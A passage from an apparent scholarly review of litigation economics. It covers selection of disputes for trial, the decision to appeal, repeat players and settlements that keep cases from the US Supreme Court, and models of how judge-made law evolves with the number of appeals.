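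The no-inferences hypothesis would be the most awkward for researchers if it were true, because they could not detect a change in the law from win rates at trial. Suppose a legislature makes the cleaning standard easier for tenants. Landlords then make better offers in the disputes they now expect to lose, so the disputes that still go to trial are again the close ones. In the extreme case, the tenants' win rate would stay the same. But Klerman and Lee (2014), in *Inferences from Litigated Cases*, showed that when the parties make errors of a realistic size, selection hides only part of a legal change.

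Unequal stakes affect which disputes go to trial. Suppose the landlord uses the same lease in many flats, so that losing in court would cost him 3,000 euros, while the tenant still stands to gain 300. With the costs used above, even a tenant who is certain of winning will go to trial only if the landlord puts her chance below one in fifteen. If he thinks it is higher, he will offer enough to satisfy her. He therefore settles most disputes he might lose and wins most of those he fights. Lee and Klerman give product liability as a typical case in which the defendant has more at stake. In patent cases the plaintiff can have more at stake, because a ruling that its patent is invalid would prevent it from enforcing the patent against anyone else. Unequal stakes also affect who appeals, as a later section explains.

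### When one side knows more

In the Priest–Klein model, both sides have equally limited information. At about the same time, economists built models in which one side knows more, and these models have largely replaced Priest–Klein in the theoretical literature. In Lucian Bebchuk's 1984 version, the uninformed side makes a single offer, which the informed side accepts or refuses.

Suppose the landlord has photographs of the flat from the day the tenant left, and the tenant does not know what they show. She offers to settle for 150 euros. A landlord whose photographs show a clean flat accepts, because he would probably lose at trial. One whose photographs show a dirty flat refuses. So the disputes that go to trial are the ones the landlord is likely to win, and many of them are not close.

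Keith Hylton showed in 1993 that the better-informed side will generally win more often in models of this kind. Three years later, Steven Shavell proved that any win rate is possible, depending on how strong and weak cases are distributed among the parties. Both results are consistent with selection, because landlords with damaging photographs settle more often than landlords with helpful ones. The disputes that go to trial therefore still differ from the rest, though the two theories disagree about the direction of the difference.

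In some later models, each side has part of the information, and a few of these models reproduce the Priest–Klein predictions. Klerman and Lee describe one they built with a third author, in which the fifty-percent limit holds under two common methods of bargaining.

Priest and Klein also assume that the parties settle whenever some sum would suit them both. But real negotiators bluff, and negotiations can fail even when a deal is available. Such failures would add ordinary disputes to the close ones at trial and make tried cases look more like a random sample. Game theorists have objected that the parties in the model never talk. If the tenant and the landlord compared their evidence honestly, their estimates would move closer together and fewer disputes would go to trial, although neither has an obvious reason to be honest.

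### Comparing settled disputes with tried ones

The best test of selection is to compare disputes that settled with disputes that went to trial. Researchers rarely make this comparison, because settlements are usually private and nobody learns how a judge would have decided the disputes that settled.

David Studdert and Michelle Mello asked experts to read files from settled and litigated medical malpractice claims and judge whether a medical error had occurred. Klerman and Lee report that 10% of the claims involving an error went to trial, compared with 23% of those without one. The difference is strong evidence of selection, but it doesn't show that close cases are the ones that go to trial. It fits the asymmetric-information models, since doctors usually know more than patients about what went wrong. It also fits the Priest–Klein model with unequal stakes, because a doctor who loses at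 trial also suffers damage to her reputation.

Medieval England provides an even more direct comparison. In the thirteenth century, victims of crime or their relatives prosecuted offenders themselves and could settle for money. From 1239, royal judges usually sent the accused to a jury even if the parties had settled. The jurors were local men who were expected to know the facts already, so they could give a verdict without the prosecutor's help. In a 1247 case, Ivo Quarel settled with a victim he had struck with a hatchet and kidnapped. The jury reported what he had done anyway, and he had to promise the king forty marks, a very large sum.

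Klerman's *The Selection of Thirteenth-Century Disputes for Litigation* collected verdicts from 1239 to 1263. Juries found the defendant guilty as charged in 82% of the settled cases and 37% of the litigated ones. (The 2025 review by Klerman and Lee attaches these two figures to the wrong groups.) In cases that the prosecutor had dropped without a settlement, juries declared 74% of defendants innocent. Litigated cases therefore differed from both the settled cases and the dropped ones.

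Klerman had to leave out 174 of 414 cases because the records were incomplete, and more than half of the known settlements have no recorded verdict. The missing verdicts could cancel the difference, though he thinks this unlikely. Jurors may also have taken a settlement as a sign of guilt. The results cannot distinguish between the two theories, because defendants had both more at stake and better information than prosecutors. If convicted, they paid fines to the king, not to the victim, so they had more to lose than the prosecutor had to gain. They also knew better than anyone whether they were guilty.

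The main contrary evidence comes from New York, where lawyers who work for a share of their client's winnings must file a statement when a case closes, including the amount of any settlement. *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City* (Helland, Klerman and colleagues, 2017) reports that 84% of the cases in the statements for 2004 to 2013 settled. In *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, Helland, Klerman and Lee (2018) found that the average settlement was very close to the average judgment, counting the trials that plaintiffs lost, and that the amounts were spread in much the same way. They suggest that selection effects may be small or even absent. Every existing model predicted some selection, so they built a new one to explain the result.

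This is a serious finding, but it concerns how much cases are worth. Two groups of cases can have the same average value and still differ in other ways. For example, a claim that depends on an unsettled point of law may be worth as much as one that depends on whether a traffic light was red. So we can't tell from the New York data whether novel disputes are more likely than others to reach a judge.

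The amount at stake does seem to matter in the US Tax Court. According to Klerman and Lee, Leandra Lederman found that larger cases there were more likely to go to trial. The trial condition predicts this, because a larger amount at stake (J) lowers the threshold for trial if costs stay the same.

Selection also begins before anyone files a lawsuit, because some people are much more willing to sue than others. Comparing settled lawsuits with tried ones misses this selection. In *The Litigious Plaintiff Hypothesis*, Eisenberg and Farber (1997) assumed that willingness to sue varies more among individuals than among companies, and predicted how trial rates would differ between the two groups as a result. Data on more than 200,000 federal civil cases generally matched their predictions.

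### How often plaintiffs actually win

Nearly every study that has checked whether plaintiffs win 50% of trials has found that they don't. J. Mark Ramseyer and Minoru Nakazato examined Japanese lawsuits over fatal car accidents and found that plaintiffs won about 80% of them. Theodore Eisenberg compared win rates across case types and districts in the US federal courts and concluded that researchers should reject the 50% prediction.

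Such results do not strictly refute Priest and Klein, who predicted a 50% win rate only when the parties have equal stakes and very accurate forecasts. They believed American litigation came close to meeting these conditions. About 1% of cases went to trial, so they inferred that the other 99% settled. But judges end many cases without a trial, as the federal figures in the previous section show. Klerman and Lee put the American settlement rate at around two-thirds and note that in other countries it is often 20% or lower. When so many disputes fail to settle, the parties' forecasts are probably not accurate enough for the 50% prediction to apply.

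Priest and Klein also had weak grounds for setting their cost threshold at one third. They based it on the share of the winnings that American lawyers commonly charge. But a client who pays this way owes the same share whether the case settles or goes to trial, so the fee does not measure how much a settlement saves.

A fairer test is whether win rates move towards 50% as trials become rarer. Joel Waldfogel tried this in 1995 with data from the US federal courts, grouped by judge and type of case. Where only about a tenth of cases went to trial, plaintiffs won close to half of the trials. Where trials were common, win rates were often far above or below 50%. In 1998 he compared early and late stages of litigation and again found that win rates moved towards 50%. The one-sided information models predict the opposite, since the better-informed side should win nearly everything as trials become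 rare. Siegelman and Waldfogel (1999), in *Toward a taxonomy of disputes*, then used the model to predict trial rates and win rates together, and it fitted four of the six types of case they studied.

The 50% prediction has also been tested in Taiwan, where litigation is cheap and fewer than 25% of cases settle, compared with more than 60% in the American federal courts. *Does the Priest and Klein Model Travel?* (Chang and Hubbard 2018), a first draft, analysed about half a million observations from Taiwan's civil courts, with unusually good information on how much money was at stake, and reported evidence in favour of the prediction. A revised version, *New Empirical Tests for Classic Litigation Selection Models*, described the support for it as "at best weak" but found strong support for the older Landes–Posner–Gould model, which predicts, among other things, that larger disputes are less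 likely to settle. The revised results make sense if Taiwan's low settlement rate puts it far from the limit.

The evidence on unequal stakes is also modest. Daniel Kessler and two colleagues found that plaintiffs' win rate was 3.8 percent lower when defendants had more at stake, a result of borderline statistical significance. The evidence against the no-inferences hypothesis is thin but clearer. Peter Siegelman and John Donohue reasoned that people who lose their jobs in a recession struggle to find new ones and so bring weaker discrimination claims. If selection were complete, plaintiffs' win rate at trial would stay the same in a recession, but it fell.

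Win rates alone may never settle which theory is right. Gelbach (2016) showed that the leading models can all be written in a common form. Chang and Hubbard explain that a researcher can therefore reconcile almost any win rate with the Priest–Klein model by changing the assumptions about stakes or information, which court records rarely show.

The case for selection rests mainly on direct comparisons, such as the malpractice files and the medieval verdicts, and does not depend on win rates. It holds in nearly every model, with New York as the main exception. A general 50% win rate has no comparable support, so it would be a mistake to assume that trial courts receive a steady supply of evenly balanced disputes. In both the malpractice files and the medieval cases, the parties mostly settled the claims that the defendant deserved to lose. If that pattern is common, the questions on which well-informed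 defendants expect to lose are among the least likely to reach a first judgment, let alone an appeal.

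## Who chooses to appeal, and who prefers that there be no ruling?

The simplest model of the decision to appeal is a comparison of money. The loser at first instance appeals if

p × G > C

where p is the chance of a reversal, G is what the loser would gain from one, and C is the cost of appealing.

Suppose an insurer refuses to pay a homeowner $4,000 for water damage. The case depends on a clause in the insurer's standard policy that no higher court has interpreted, and the homeowner loses. Her lawyer gives her a 30% chance on appeal, so an appeal is worth $1,200 to her on average. If appealing costs $3,000, she should accept the ruling unless her chance is above 75%. If it costs $500, she should appeal, since she needs only a chance above 12.5%.

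Even then, the appellate court may never interpret the clause. If the insurer would also spend $500, it expects the appeal to cost it $1,700 in total, while the homeowner expects to come out $700 ahead. Both would prefer any payment between $700 and $1,700 to an appeal, so they will probably settle.

### What a precedent is worth

Now suppose the homeowner won and the insurer must decide whether to appeal. It has 20 other claims of $4,000 under the same clause, and while the question stays open it settles them for half their value, or $40,000 in total. A precedent in its favour would save it that $40,000. A precedent against it would force it to pay those claims in full, which would cost another $40,000. If V stands for this amount, the insurer appeals if

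p(G + V) − (1 − p)V > C

The table compares the two parties, each in the position of having lost at first instance.

| Chance of reversal | Value of an appeal to the homeowner | Value of an appeal to the insurer | Who appeals at a cost of $3,000 | Who appeals at a cost of $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $1,200 | −$14,800 | Neither | Homeowner only |
| 60% | $2,400 | $10,400 | Insurer only | Both |

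Cutting the cost of an appeal changes the homeowner's decision in both rows but doesn't change the insurer's. With a 30% chance of winning, the insurer would not appeal even if appealing were free. If the homeowner had lost but had a 70% chance of winning on appeal, the insurer would expect to lose $18,800 from a ruling, so it would pay her much more than her $4,000 to drop the case.

This result depends on the other policyholders not knowing how strong their claims are. If they knew they had a 70% chance of winning and held out for 70% of their money, the insurer would gain nothing on average by avoiding a precedent. Its appeal would then be worth $1,200, the same as the homeowner's.

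A ruling would also help people outside the case, such as customers of other insurers that use the same clause. Neither side has any reason to count that benefit when deciding whether to seek a ruling. If an appeal costs $3,000, the homeowner will leave the meaning of the clause unsettled, even when a clear answer would be worth millions of dollars to everyone else.

### Can losers recognise a mistake?

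In an influential paper, *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995), the economist Steven Shavell argued that losing parties have information about which decisions are wrong. If they appeal mainly against those, the higher court can correct errors cheaply because it hears only a fraction of all cases. Shavell used this to explain why a society might prefer an appeals process to spending more on trials, and why losers start appeals instead of the higher court choosing which decisions to review.

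An appeal has to cost enough to deter losers who know the ruling was right, but not so much that it deters those who know it was wrong. Suppose an appellate court reverses 80% of wrong rulings and 10% of right ones. A loser who knows that a $4,000 ruling was wrong expects to gain $3,200 from an appeal, while one who knows that it was right expects to gain $400. Any cost between $400 and $3,200 will deter only the loser who knows the ruling was right.

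But suppose that two rulings in seven are wrong and the losers can't tell which. Every loser then has a 30% chance of reversal and expects to gain $1,200 from it. If an appeal costs $500, they all appeal, and if it costs $3,000, none of them does, so no price leads losers to appeal only the wrong rulings. A published reply, *A Comment on The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, calls the idea that losers bring only legitimate appeals an "assumption/result" of Shavell's model.

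That assumption looks weakest for people without a lawyer, who file half of all federal appeals, though nobody appears to have tested it on them directly. The low reversal rates for prisoners' petitions suggest that many people appeal against rulings that were right. Epstein, Landes and Posner (2013), in *The Behavior of Federal Judges*, similarly write that a substantial fraction of the cases filed in federal district courts, many of them by people without lawyers, have no possible merit. But some of the failed appeals may have rested on a good argument that the person could not explain or that a busy court gave little attention. Counts of appeals also leave out people who never realise that a ruling was wrong.

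Legal errors are especially hard for a layperson to see. The homeowner knows whether her pipe burst overnight, but not whether the judge misread the policy. In a novel dispute, even her lawyer can only guess. Shavell's argument therefore gives little reason to expect losers to bring novel questions to appellate courts. He treats lawmaking as a separate justification for appeals.

Appeals may also improve decisions that nobody appeals. Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, argued that judges and other decision-makers avoid bad decisions because they expect the losers to appeal. A low appeal rate could then mean that the threat of appeal is working. But the threat is weak where the judge knows that the loser can't afford an appeal, and some judges may take less care if they expect a higher court to catch their mistakes. If software made the first decision, the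 threat would presumably have to influence the people who build and run it, because software has no reputation to protect.

### How repeat players shape precedent

The insurer in the example is what the American law professor Marc Galanter called a repeat player. *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (Galanter 1974) contrasted repeat players with "one-shotters", who rarely go to court, such as a person injured in a car accident. A repeat player expects many similar cases, has little at stake in any one of them, and has the resources to pursue its long-term interests. It can settle the cases likely to produce a bad rule and appeal those likely to produce a good one. One-shotters have no later cases to consider, so they will usually give up the chance of a good precedent in return for money. Because courts wait for parties to bring them cases, Galanter expected precedents to favour repeat players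 even if judges treat both sides alike.

One of his examples is Stewart Macaulay's 1966 study of American car manufacturers and their dealers. The Good Faith Act had given dealers new rights against the manufacturers, and the courts had to work out what it required. A manufacturer could afford to spend $40,000 on lawyers for a case it could have settled for $10,000, because it wanted guidelines for the future. It could settle when the facts favoured the dealer and fight when they did not. The dealers cared more about money than precedent, and a lawyer working for a share of the winnings could give each case only so much time. According to Macaulay, the result was a series of cases favourable to the manufacturers.

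The US government chooses its appeals in a similar way. The Solicitor General, who represents it in the Supreme Court, decides which defeats to take there. Galanter cites figures from 1971 showing that the Solicitor General approved an appeal in a tenth of the cases the government could have taken to the Court, while the government's opponents appealed in nearly half of theirs. The government won about 70% of the appeals it brought, only slightly more than the two-thirds that appellants won in general, so these old figures don't show that being selective helped it much.

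Galanter described his essay as speculative and acknowledged limits to its argument. Only a small fraction of litigation involves disagreement about what the rules are, and organisations don't always follow their long-term interests. For example, an insurer's employee may let a large claim go to trial because approving an expensive settlement could damage his career.

*The Two Motifs of "Why the Haves Come Out Ahead"*, a review of the work that followed Galanter, reports that a large body of studies supports the claim that repeat players do well. But a company can win more often because it has better lawyers or stronger cases, without having influenced the rules. There is less evidence for the narrower claim that selective settlement tilts precedent. *Why the "haves" do not necessarily come out ahead*, a study of one British ombudsman scheme, suggests that large firms find it harder to "play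 for rules" in informal procedures whose outcomes do not follow clear rules.

Most one-shotters may not want a precedent. Galanter cites a survey that asked Detroit residents how they had wanted their most serious problem settled. None of those with a landlord–tenant problem said they wanted justice or vindication of their legal rights, compared with 4% of those with a problem over an expensive purchase and 31% of those with a discrimination problem.

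### Settling to keep a case from the Supreme Court

Nobody knows how often parties settle to prevent a precedent. The clearest American examples are cases that the parties settled after the Supreme Court had agreed to hear them.

In 1989 the school board of Piscataway, New Jersey, had to lay off one of two equally senior teachers. It kept Debra Williams, who was black, for the sake of diversity, and dismissed Sharon Taxman, who was white. Taxman won $123,000, and a federal appeals court ruled broadly that employers may not prefer a black worker to a white one except to remedy past discrimination. The board took the case to the Supreme Court against the advice of some civil rights advocates, according to Education Week (1997).

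Less than two months before the hearing, a group of civil rights leaders agreed to pay over $308,000 of a $433,500 settlement for Taxman and her lawyers because they feared that the justices would use the case to outlaw most affirmative action. "Bad cases make bad law," one of them explained, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Civil Rights Leaders Pay to Settle Key Bias Case*. A lawyer for the National School Boards Association told the newspaper that she could recall no other case in which an outside group had paid off the plaintiff. The payment fits the appeal condition, because the leaders were paying to prevent a precedent that would have applied to employers across the country.

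Two housing cases followed a similar course. Both raised the question of whether the federal Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers "disparate impact". Under this theory, a policy can be unlawful because it harms a racial or other protected group disproportionately and without good reason, even if nobody intended to discriminate.

In the first case, *Magner v. Gallagher*, an appeals court had allowed a challenge claiming that St. Paul, Minnesota's strict enforcement of its housing code raised rents and so hurt minority tenants. The city asked the Supreme Court to reverse, then withdrew its appeal in 2012 after the Justice Department urged it to. The department also declined to join two lawsuits that accused the city of defrauding the federal government.

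Members of Congress disagreed sharply over whether this bargain was proper. The House Oversight Committee's *Department of Justice's (DOJ) Quid Pro Quo with St. Paul* (2013), a Republican staff report, claims that the department gave up the chance to recover as much as $200 million. The committee Democrats' *House Democratic Memo* replies that the city proposed the link, that ethics officials cleared it, and that the department had already decided the main fraud case was too weak to join. The motive is not in dispute, and the memo quotes a senior Justice Department official who said there was "a risk of bad law" if the Court took up the question.

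The second case came from Mount Holly, New Jersey, where residents of a mostly black and Hispanic neighbourhood were fighting a plan to demolish their homes. The township settled in November 2013, three weeks before the Supreme Court hearing, and promised new homes to some residents and relocation allowances to others. The New York Times' *Fair-Housing Case Is Settled Before It Reaches Supreme Court* (2013) reported that civil rights groups welcomed the settlement because they were wary of a ruling. The residents had their own reasons to accept, since some could now stay.

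The U.S. Supreme Court eventually decided the question in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), holding five to four that the Act covers disparate impact. The settlements had delayed a ruling by about three years, and civil rights groups largely got the one they wanted. But the ruling also set limits. For example, a statistical disparity is not enough unless the plaintiff can identify a policy that caused it.

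The delay gave the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) time to issue a regulation supporting disparate-impact claims. *Did We Dodge a Bullet?*, written by the public-interest litigation group Public Justice while the Mount Holly settlement was pending, suggested that the regulation could influence the Court. But the majority relied mainly on the wording of the Act, earlier discrimination cases and amendments Congress had passed in 1988. All of these were available in 2012, when the same nine justices were on the Court. The groups may therefore have spent three years avoiding a case they would have won.

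Settlement could do no more than postpone this ruling, because so many other people had an interest in the question. By the time Mount Holly settled, insurers had sued over the HUD regulation, according to Harvard Law School's *Settlement of Mount Holly case prevents Supreme Court from addressing disparate impact*. If only one company uses a clause, it may be able to avoid a ruling for much longer by settling with each customer who objects. Parties can also avoid precedents by withdrawing an appeal, as some do in Germany, or by accepting defeat at first instance, as the Australian government did over its Robodebt welfare scheme. Later sections cover both.

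### Who has a reason to seek a ruling?

Some organisations go to court mainly to obtain a precedent, by bringing test cases. The Inclusive Communities Project, which won the 2015 ruling, is a nonprofit that helps low-income families in Texas find housing. The Institute for Justice, a small law firm that opposes racial preferences, brings cases from the other side of politics. Such a group hardly cares about the $4,000 at stake and includes at least part of the public benefit in its calculation. But a test-case organisation is also a repeat player. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund, part of the coalition that paid Taxman, had as much reason to prevent a bad precedent as to seek a good one.

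Class actions make an appeal worthwhile by combining many people's similar claims in one lawsuit. If 1,000 homeowners had lost $4,000 each, a 30% chance of reversal would be worth $1.2 million, and the $3,000 cost would hardly matter. But the insurer would have much more reason to settle, and one settlement could end all 1,000 claims without a ruling on the clause.

Contingency fees, which lawyers take as a share of the winnings, help clients who have no cash, but not clients whose claims are small. A lawyer who takes a third of the winnings would expect to earn $400 from the homeowner's appeal, less than the $500 it would cost. Litigation funders, investors who pay for lawsuits in return for a share of the proceeds, face the same problem with small claims. A lawyer or funder with hundreds of similar cases would gain from a good precedent but lose from a bad one. These effects follow from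 the appeal condition, but their size in practice is uncertain.

Government lawyers are the most likely to consider the public benefit, since they represent the public. But a government's view of what the public interest requires can change. In the Piscataway case, the Justice Department first sued the school board over Taxman's dismissal. Under the Clinton administration, the department argued that the board had acted lawfully, and it eventually withdrew, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States and Taxman v. Piscataway Township*. HUD has also changed course on disparate impact. According to HUD (2026), the department replaced its 2013 regulation in 2020, and in January 2026 it proposed to rescind its rules on the subject. Georgetown Law's *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* warns that this would leave the interpretation of the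 law entirely to the courts, and therefore dependent on which cases parties choose to bring.

### Selection higher up the hierarchy

If parties drop the cases that existing law clearly settles, the remaining cases should leave judges more room for their own views. Epstein, Landes and Posner tested whether ideology matters more as cases move up the federal courts. They cite Daniel Pinello's survey of earlier studies, which found that ideology affected votes about twice as strongly in the Supreme Court as in the courts of appeals. They also report that the effect is weaker still in the district courts.

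Selection would produce this pattern, but so could other causes. Supreme Court justices choose most of their cases and can overrule their own precedents, and no higher court can reverse them. They would probably have more freedom than district judges even if both heard the same cases. District judges also have some freedom, because appellate courts defer to many of their decisions. The more faithfully an appellate court defers, the more room a district judge has to follow personal preferences, which Epstein and colleagues call the "paradox of discretion."

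Ideology can also affect who appeals, because it changes the chance of reversal. Epstein and colleagues cite a study of the Eighth Circuit, the court that heard *Magner*, where most judges had been appointed by Republican presidents. The study found that the court reversed district judges appointed by Democratic presidents significantly more often than those appointed by Republicans. Losing parties therefore had more reason to appeal the Democratic appointees' rulings, even if both groups of judges made the same number of mistakes.

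## How many appealed cases does case law need in order to change?

When parties settle to avoid an unwelcome precedent, appellate courts lose cases that could have developed the law. How much this matters depends on how many cases the courts need. Sometimes one is enough. For example, a single appeal over a fixed cleaning fee could decide the issue for every lease in the country.

But the answer may be bad, or it may stop working when landlords change their leases. Judges may need to see several kinds of fees and tenancies to find a good rule. If a rule goes bad, they can replace it only when someone appeals after the harm has become visible. Since the 1970s, economists have built models of how litigation changes legal rules. These models show what the minimum number of appeals would depend on, but they don't give the number.

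### What a single case can teach a judge

Suppose an appellate court has allowed a 50-euro cleaning fee and struck down a 300-euro one, and the best rule would draw the line somewhere in between. A correct decision about a 175-euro fee would halve the range where the line could be. Five correct decisions, each about a fee at the midpoint of the remaining range, would narrow it to less than 8 euros. Further appeals over 300-euro fees would not narrow it, however many the court decided.

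Most legal questions depend on more than one measurable fact. Callander and Clark, in *Precedent and Doctrine in a Complicated World*, point out that a court has to understand the dispute, find the right doctrine for it, and explain that doctrine well enough for later courts to reason from it, all in one case. Their model assumes that facts and legal results are related in a complicated way, so a single case reveals only part of a good rule. If the fairness of a cleaning fee also depends on the length of the tenancy and the state of the flat, five cases will be far too few.

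### Do bad rules attract more appeals?

In 1977, Paul Rubin and George Priest (of the Priest–Klein model) separately argued that litigation could make the law more efficient even if judges didn't try to. A rule is efficient if it produces the greatest total benefit, after costs, for the people it affects. An inefficient rule wastes money, so the parties have more to gain by fighting over it. More of these disputes go to court instead of settling, which gives judges more chances to replace the rule. Efficient rules attract fewer challenges, so they last longer.

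Suppose a bad rule comes before an appellate court every 5 years on average and a good one every 20 years, and the judges choose between the two rules by tossing a coin each time. In the long run, the good rule would be in force 80% of the time. If both kinds of appeal became ten times rarer, the good rule would still be in force 80% of the time, but a bad rule would last 100 years on average instead of 10, so the law would improve more slowly.

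Parties don't lose or drop appeals evenly, though. If businesses that profit from the bad rule settle three out of four challenges to it, the good rule is in force only half the time. Rubin's version of the argument works best when both sides expect to face the same rule again, and a tenant rarely does. A rule can also waste a large sum in total while costing each person only 20 euros, so nobody has much reason to appeal.

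In 1992 the legal economist Gillian Hadfield raised a different objection, arguing that courts learn only from the disputes in front of them, which are a biased sample of the situations a rule affects. For example, if a court bans fixed cleaning fees, landlords who obey may raise rents or refuse short tenancies. Nobody sues them, because they have not broken the rule. The judges see only the landlords who kept charging the fee, and may conclude that the ban should be stricter. More appeals of the same kind would make the judges more confident, but they would still not learn about the higher rents or refused tenancies.

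### Improvement by judges

In other models, the improvement comes from what judges do with the cases they receive. *The Evolution of Common Law* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2007) assumes that appellate judges have policy preferences and can distinguish a precedent, though doing so is a burden to them. Distinguishing a precedent means holding that the new case differs from it in a way that matters, which leaves the old ruling in place but adds a condition to the rule.

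A judge who favours landlords might hold that the ban on fixed fees does not cover furnished flats. Even if her motive is partisan, her ruling makes the law depend on whether a flat is furnished, which can affect the cost of cleaning. Later, a judge who favours tenants might add a condition that helps them. In the model, the biases cancel out on average and the law becomes more precise. Gennaioli and Shleifer call this the "Cardozo theorem", after the American judge Benjamin Cardozo.

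This process needs judges who disagree and new cases that differ from old ones. Replacing precedents outright works less well. Gennaioli and Shleifer (2007), in *Overruling and the Instability of Law*, found that this produces unstable rules that rarely become efficient. Their working paper *The Evolution of Precedent* covers both methods and concludes that the law converges to efficient rules only in very special circumstances, but that its evolution is beneficial on average under more plausible ones.

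Judges also have limited time. *A Theory of Rational Jurisprudence* (Baker and Mezzetti, 2010) models a court that does not know the best rule but can learn it by investigating cases. The court can study a new case in full, or save effort by deciding it the same way as a similar earlier one. With precedents on fees of 50 and 300 euros, a dispute over a 290-euro fee is hardly worth studying, but one over a 175-euro fee may be.

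As the gap between precedents narrows, the court has less to gain from studying another case. Eventually it stops studying them, and any remaining mistakes stay in the law. The law ends up with a mix of efficient and inefficient rules, and more of them are inefficient when careful decisions take a lot of effort relative to the harm mistakes cause. In the published version, Baker and Mezzetti add that a court will sometimes treat identical cases differently, though less often as it learns. One can infer from the model that extra appeals could slow the law's development if they leave judges less time to study the cases that matter.

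### How precedents reduce the supply of cases

Clear precedents make disputes easier to settle, which leaves fewer cases that could set new precedents. Richard Posner, a judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, suggested that this produces a cycle. *The dynamics of the legal system* (Dari-Mattiacci, Deffains and Lovat, 2011) turned his idea into a mathematical model.

In a 2008 draft of the paper, Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues consider a dispute between strangers, such as the victim of an accident and the person who caused it. Each side estimates what share of the loss the court will award. Under the Landes–Posner–Gould condition, with the cost of settling set to zero, they go to trial if the plaintiff's estimate exceeds the defendant's by more than their combined trial costs divided by the loss. When the law is more uncertain, the estimates tend to be further apart and more disputes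 go to trial.

Two forces then act on uncertainty. Social and technological change makes old precedents less useful, which increases it, and new precedents reduce it. The output of precedents rises when the number of cases filed is above a threshold, a, and falls when it is below. Under these assumptions, uncertainty and litigation move in a repeating cycle:

| Stage | Uncertainty | Litigation | What is happening |
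|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Falls | Falls | Many recent cases have clarified the law |
| 2 | Rises | Falls | Too few cases reach court to keep precedents up to date |
| 3 | Rises | Rises | Forecasts diverge and more settlements fail |
| 4 | Falls | Rises | The new cases begin to clarify the law |

The threshold is the closest thing in these models to a minimum number of cases, but the draft gives it no value and does not explain how to measure it. The draft also counts all precedents as equally informative and assumes a constant total number of disputes.

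In this model, a shortage of precedents eventually corrects itself, because people go back to court when the law is uncertain. Attempts to reduce litigation may therefore partly undo themselves. But the correction depends on trials being affordable relative to the amount in dispute. The two sides' estimates both lie between 0 and 1, so they can't differ by more than 1. If a trial costs the two sides more than the amount in dispute, the gap needed for a trial is above 1, and they won't go to trial however uncertain the law is. This could easily be true of a dispute over a 300-euro deposit, and the law on such disputes could then stay unclear indefinitely.

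### A test in construction law

Posner had also proposed that judge-made law tends to become efficient, and he later helped to test the idea. In *The Evolution of a Legal Rule*, Niblett, Posner and Shleifer (2010) collected 461 appellate decisions by American state courts between 1970 and 2005 on the economic loss rule in construction disputes. Broadly, this rule stops people from suing in tort over purely financial losses and leaves them with whatever rights their contracts give them. It might apply to a homeowner whose builder's poor work has lowered the value of the house but injured nobody.

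Niblett and colleagues found that the law did not settle on a stable rule and evolved differently in different states. If litigation steadily replaced bad rules with good ones, the states should have moved towards a stable rule. How the law evolved also depended on which legal claims plaintiffs chose to make.

The study covers only one rule in one industry. The law may have failed to converge because each state had too few cases, since 461 decisions spread evenly over the fifty states would be about nine per state, or one every four years. Or the law might have kept moving however many cases there were, as the models of overruling and of litigation cycles would predict. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that a few hundred appeals will produce a settled rule.

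### How the US Supreme Court chooses its cases

The US Supreme Court shapes national law with very few cases. In its October 2024 term, filings fell from 4,223 to 3,856, according to Wichita Liberty's *2025 Year-End Report on the Federal Judiciary*. The Court heard argument in 73 cases and decided 64 of them in 56 signed opinions, the ABA Journal reports. That is about one signed opinion for every 69 cases filed. The Congressional Research Service counts 68 decided cases, probably because it includes unsigned decisions.

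In the 1980s the Supreme Court decided more than 160 cases a year, according to SCOTUSblog, whereas in each of the six terms up to 2024 it issued between 52 and 59 signed decisions after argument. In January 2026, Buehler reported in *Supreme Court Caseload Hits 160-Year Low* that the Court would hear argument in fewer cases that term than in any since the Civil War. The Court has heard an average of 60 arguments a year since the 2021 term, according to Ballotpedia's *Robe & Gavel* (2026).

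A legal system needs more than 60 appeals a year. The justices can be selective because the lower courts supply them with thousands of cases. One of their main reasons for taking a case is that lower courts disagree about federal law. *The Supreme Court's Crisis of Authority* (Post, 2026) cites an estimate that such disagreements account for about 45% of the Court's cases. A conflict between two circuits requires at least two appeals on the same question, one in each circuit. By the time the conflict reaches the justices, several judges have worked through the arguments and applied the competing rules to different facts.

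The Court does not appear to be short of cases. Post also cites an estimate that the Court resolves only about a third of the conflicts between circuits. Lawyers told Buehler that the shrinking docket may have more to do with the Court's culture than with its growing number of emergency applications. The Court could probably lose many petitions before it ran out of important questions. Lower appellate courts might run short sooner, since they have to work with the appeals that parties bring.

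### Can a court make law from fewer cases?

Before the Judiciary Act of 1925, the Court had to decide many appeals whether or not they mattered to anyone else. Post's figures show how much its work has changed since then:

| | 1924 term | 2005–2011 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 231 signed majority opinions | 78 fully argued cases a year |
| Average length of a majority opinion | 6 pages | 16 pages |
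| Average time from argument to opinion | About 70 days | 95 days |
| Unanimous | About 90% | 34% |

The older caseload was large, but much of it was routine. When Justice John Clarke explained his resignation in 1922, he complained that much more than half of the cases were not very important. Two other justices told Congress that perhaps a third or a half of the cases did not need the Court's attention. Those two had a reason to exaggerate, since they were asking for the power to turn cases away, but Clarke was leaving and had less to gain.

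The Act let the Court choose many more of its cases, and a 1988 statute let it choose almost all of them. Robert Post, a law professor at Yale, argues that this freedom has undermined the Court's authority. He says American courts are legitimate mainly because people need someone impartial to settle their disputes, and that courts may make law only as a by-product of settling them. That is why lawyers treat the reasoning a decision requires, called the holding, as binding, and can disregard other remarks, called dicta.

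A court that chooses cases for the legal questions they raise reverses this order, using the dispute as an occasion to make law. Post's example is *Trump v. United States* (2024), on former presidents' immunity from prosecution. At the hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch said, "We're writing a rule for the ages." Post thinks that Americans have no agreed justification for such lawmaking, and that the Court loses public support when it makes law while claiming only to apply existing law.

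In an article for the same symposium, Thomas Hardiman, a federal appeals judge, rejects the claim that today's Court is as committed to lawmaking as the Court of the 1950s and 1960s under Chief Justice Earl Warren, and he defends the comparison of judges to umpires. Post replies that the recent decisions on abortion and affirmative action show the opposite. Post's figures show that the Court writes longer and more divided opinions than it did a century ago, but not that choosing its own cases has reduced public trust in it. He accepts that there are other causes too, such as political polarisation.

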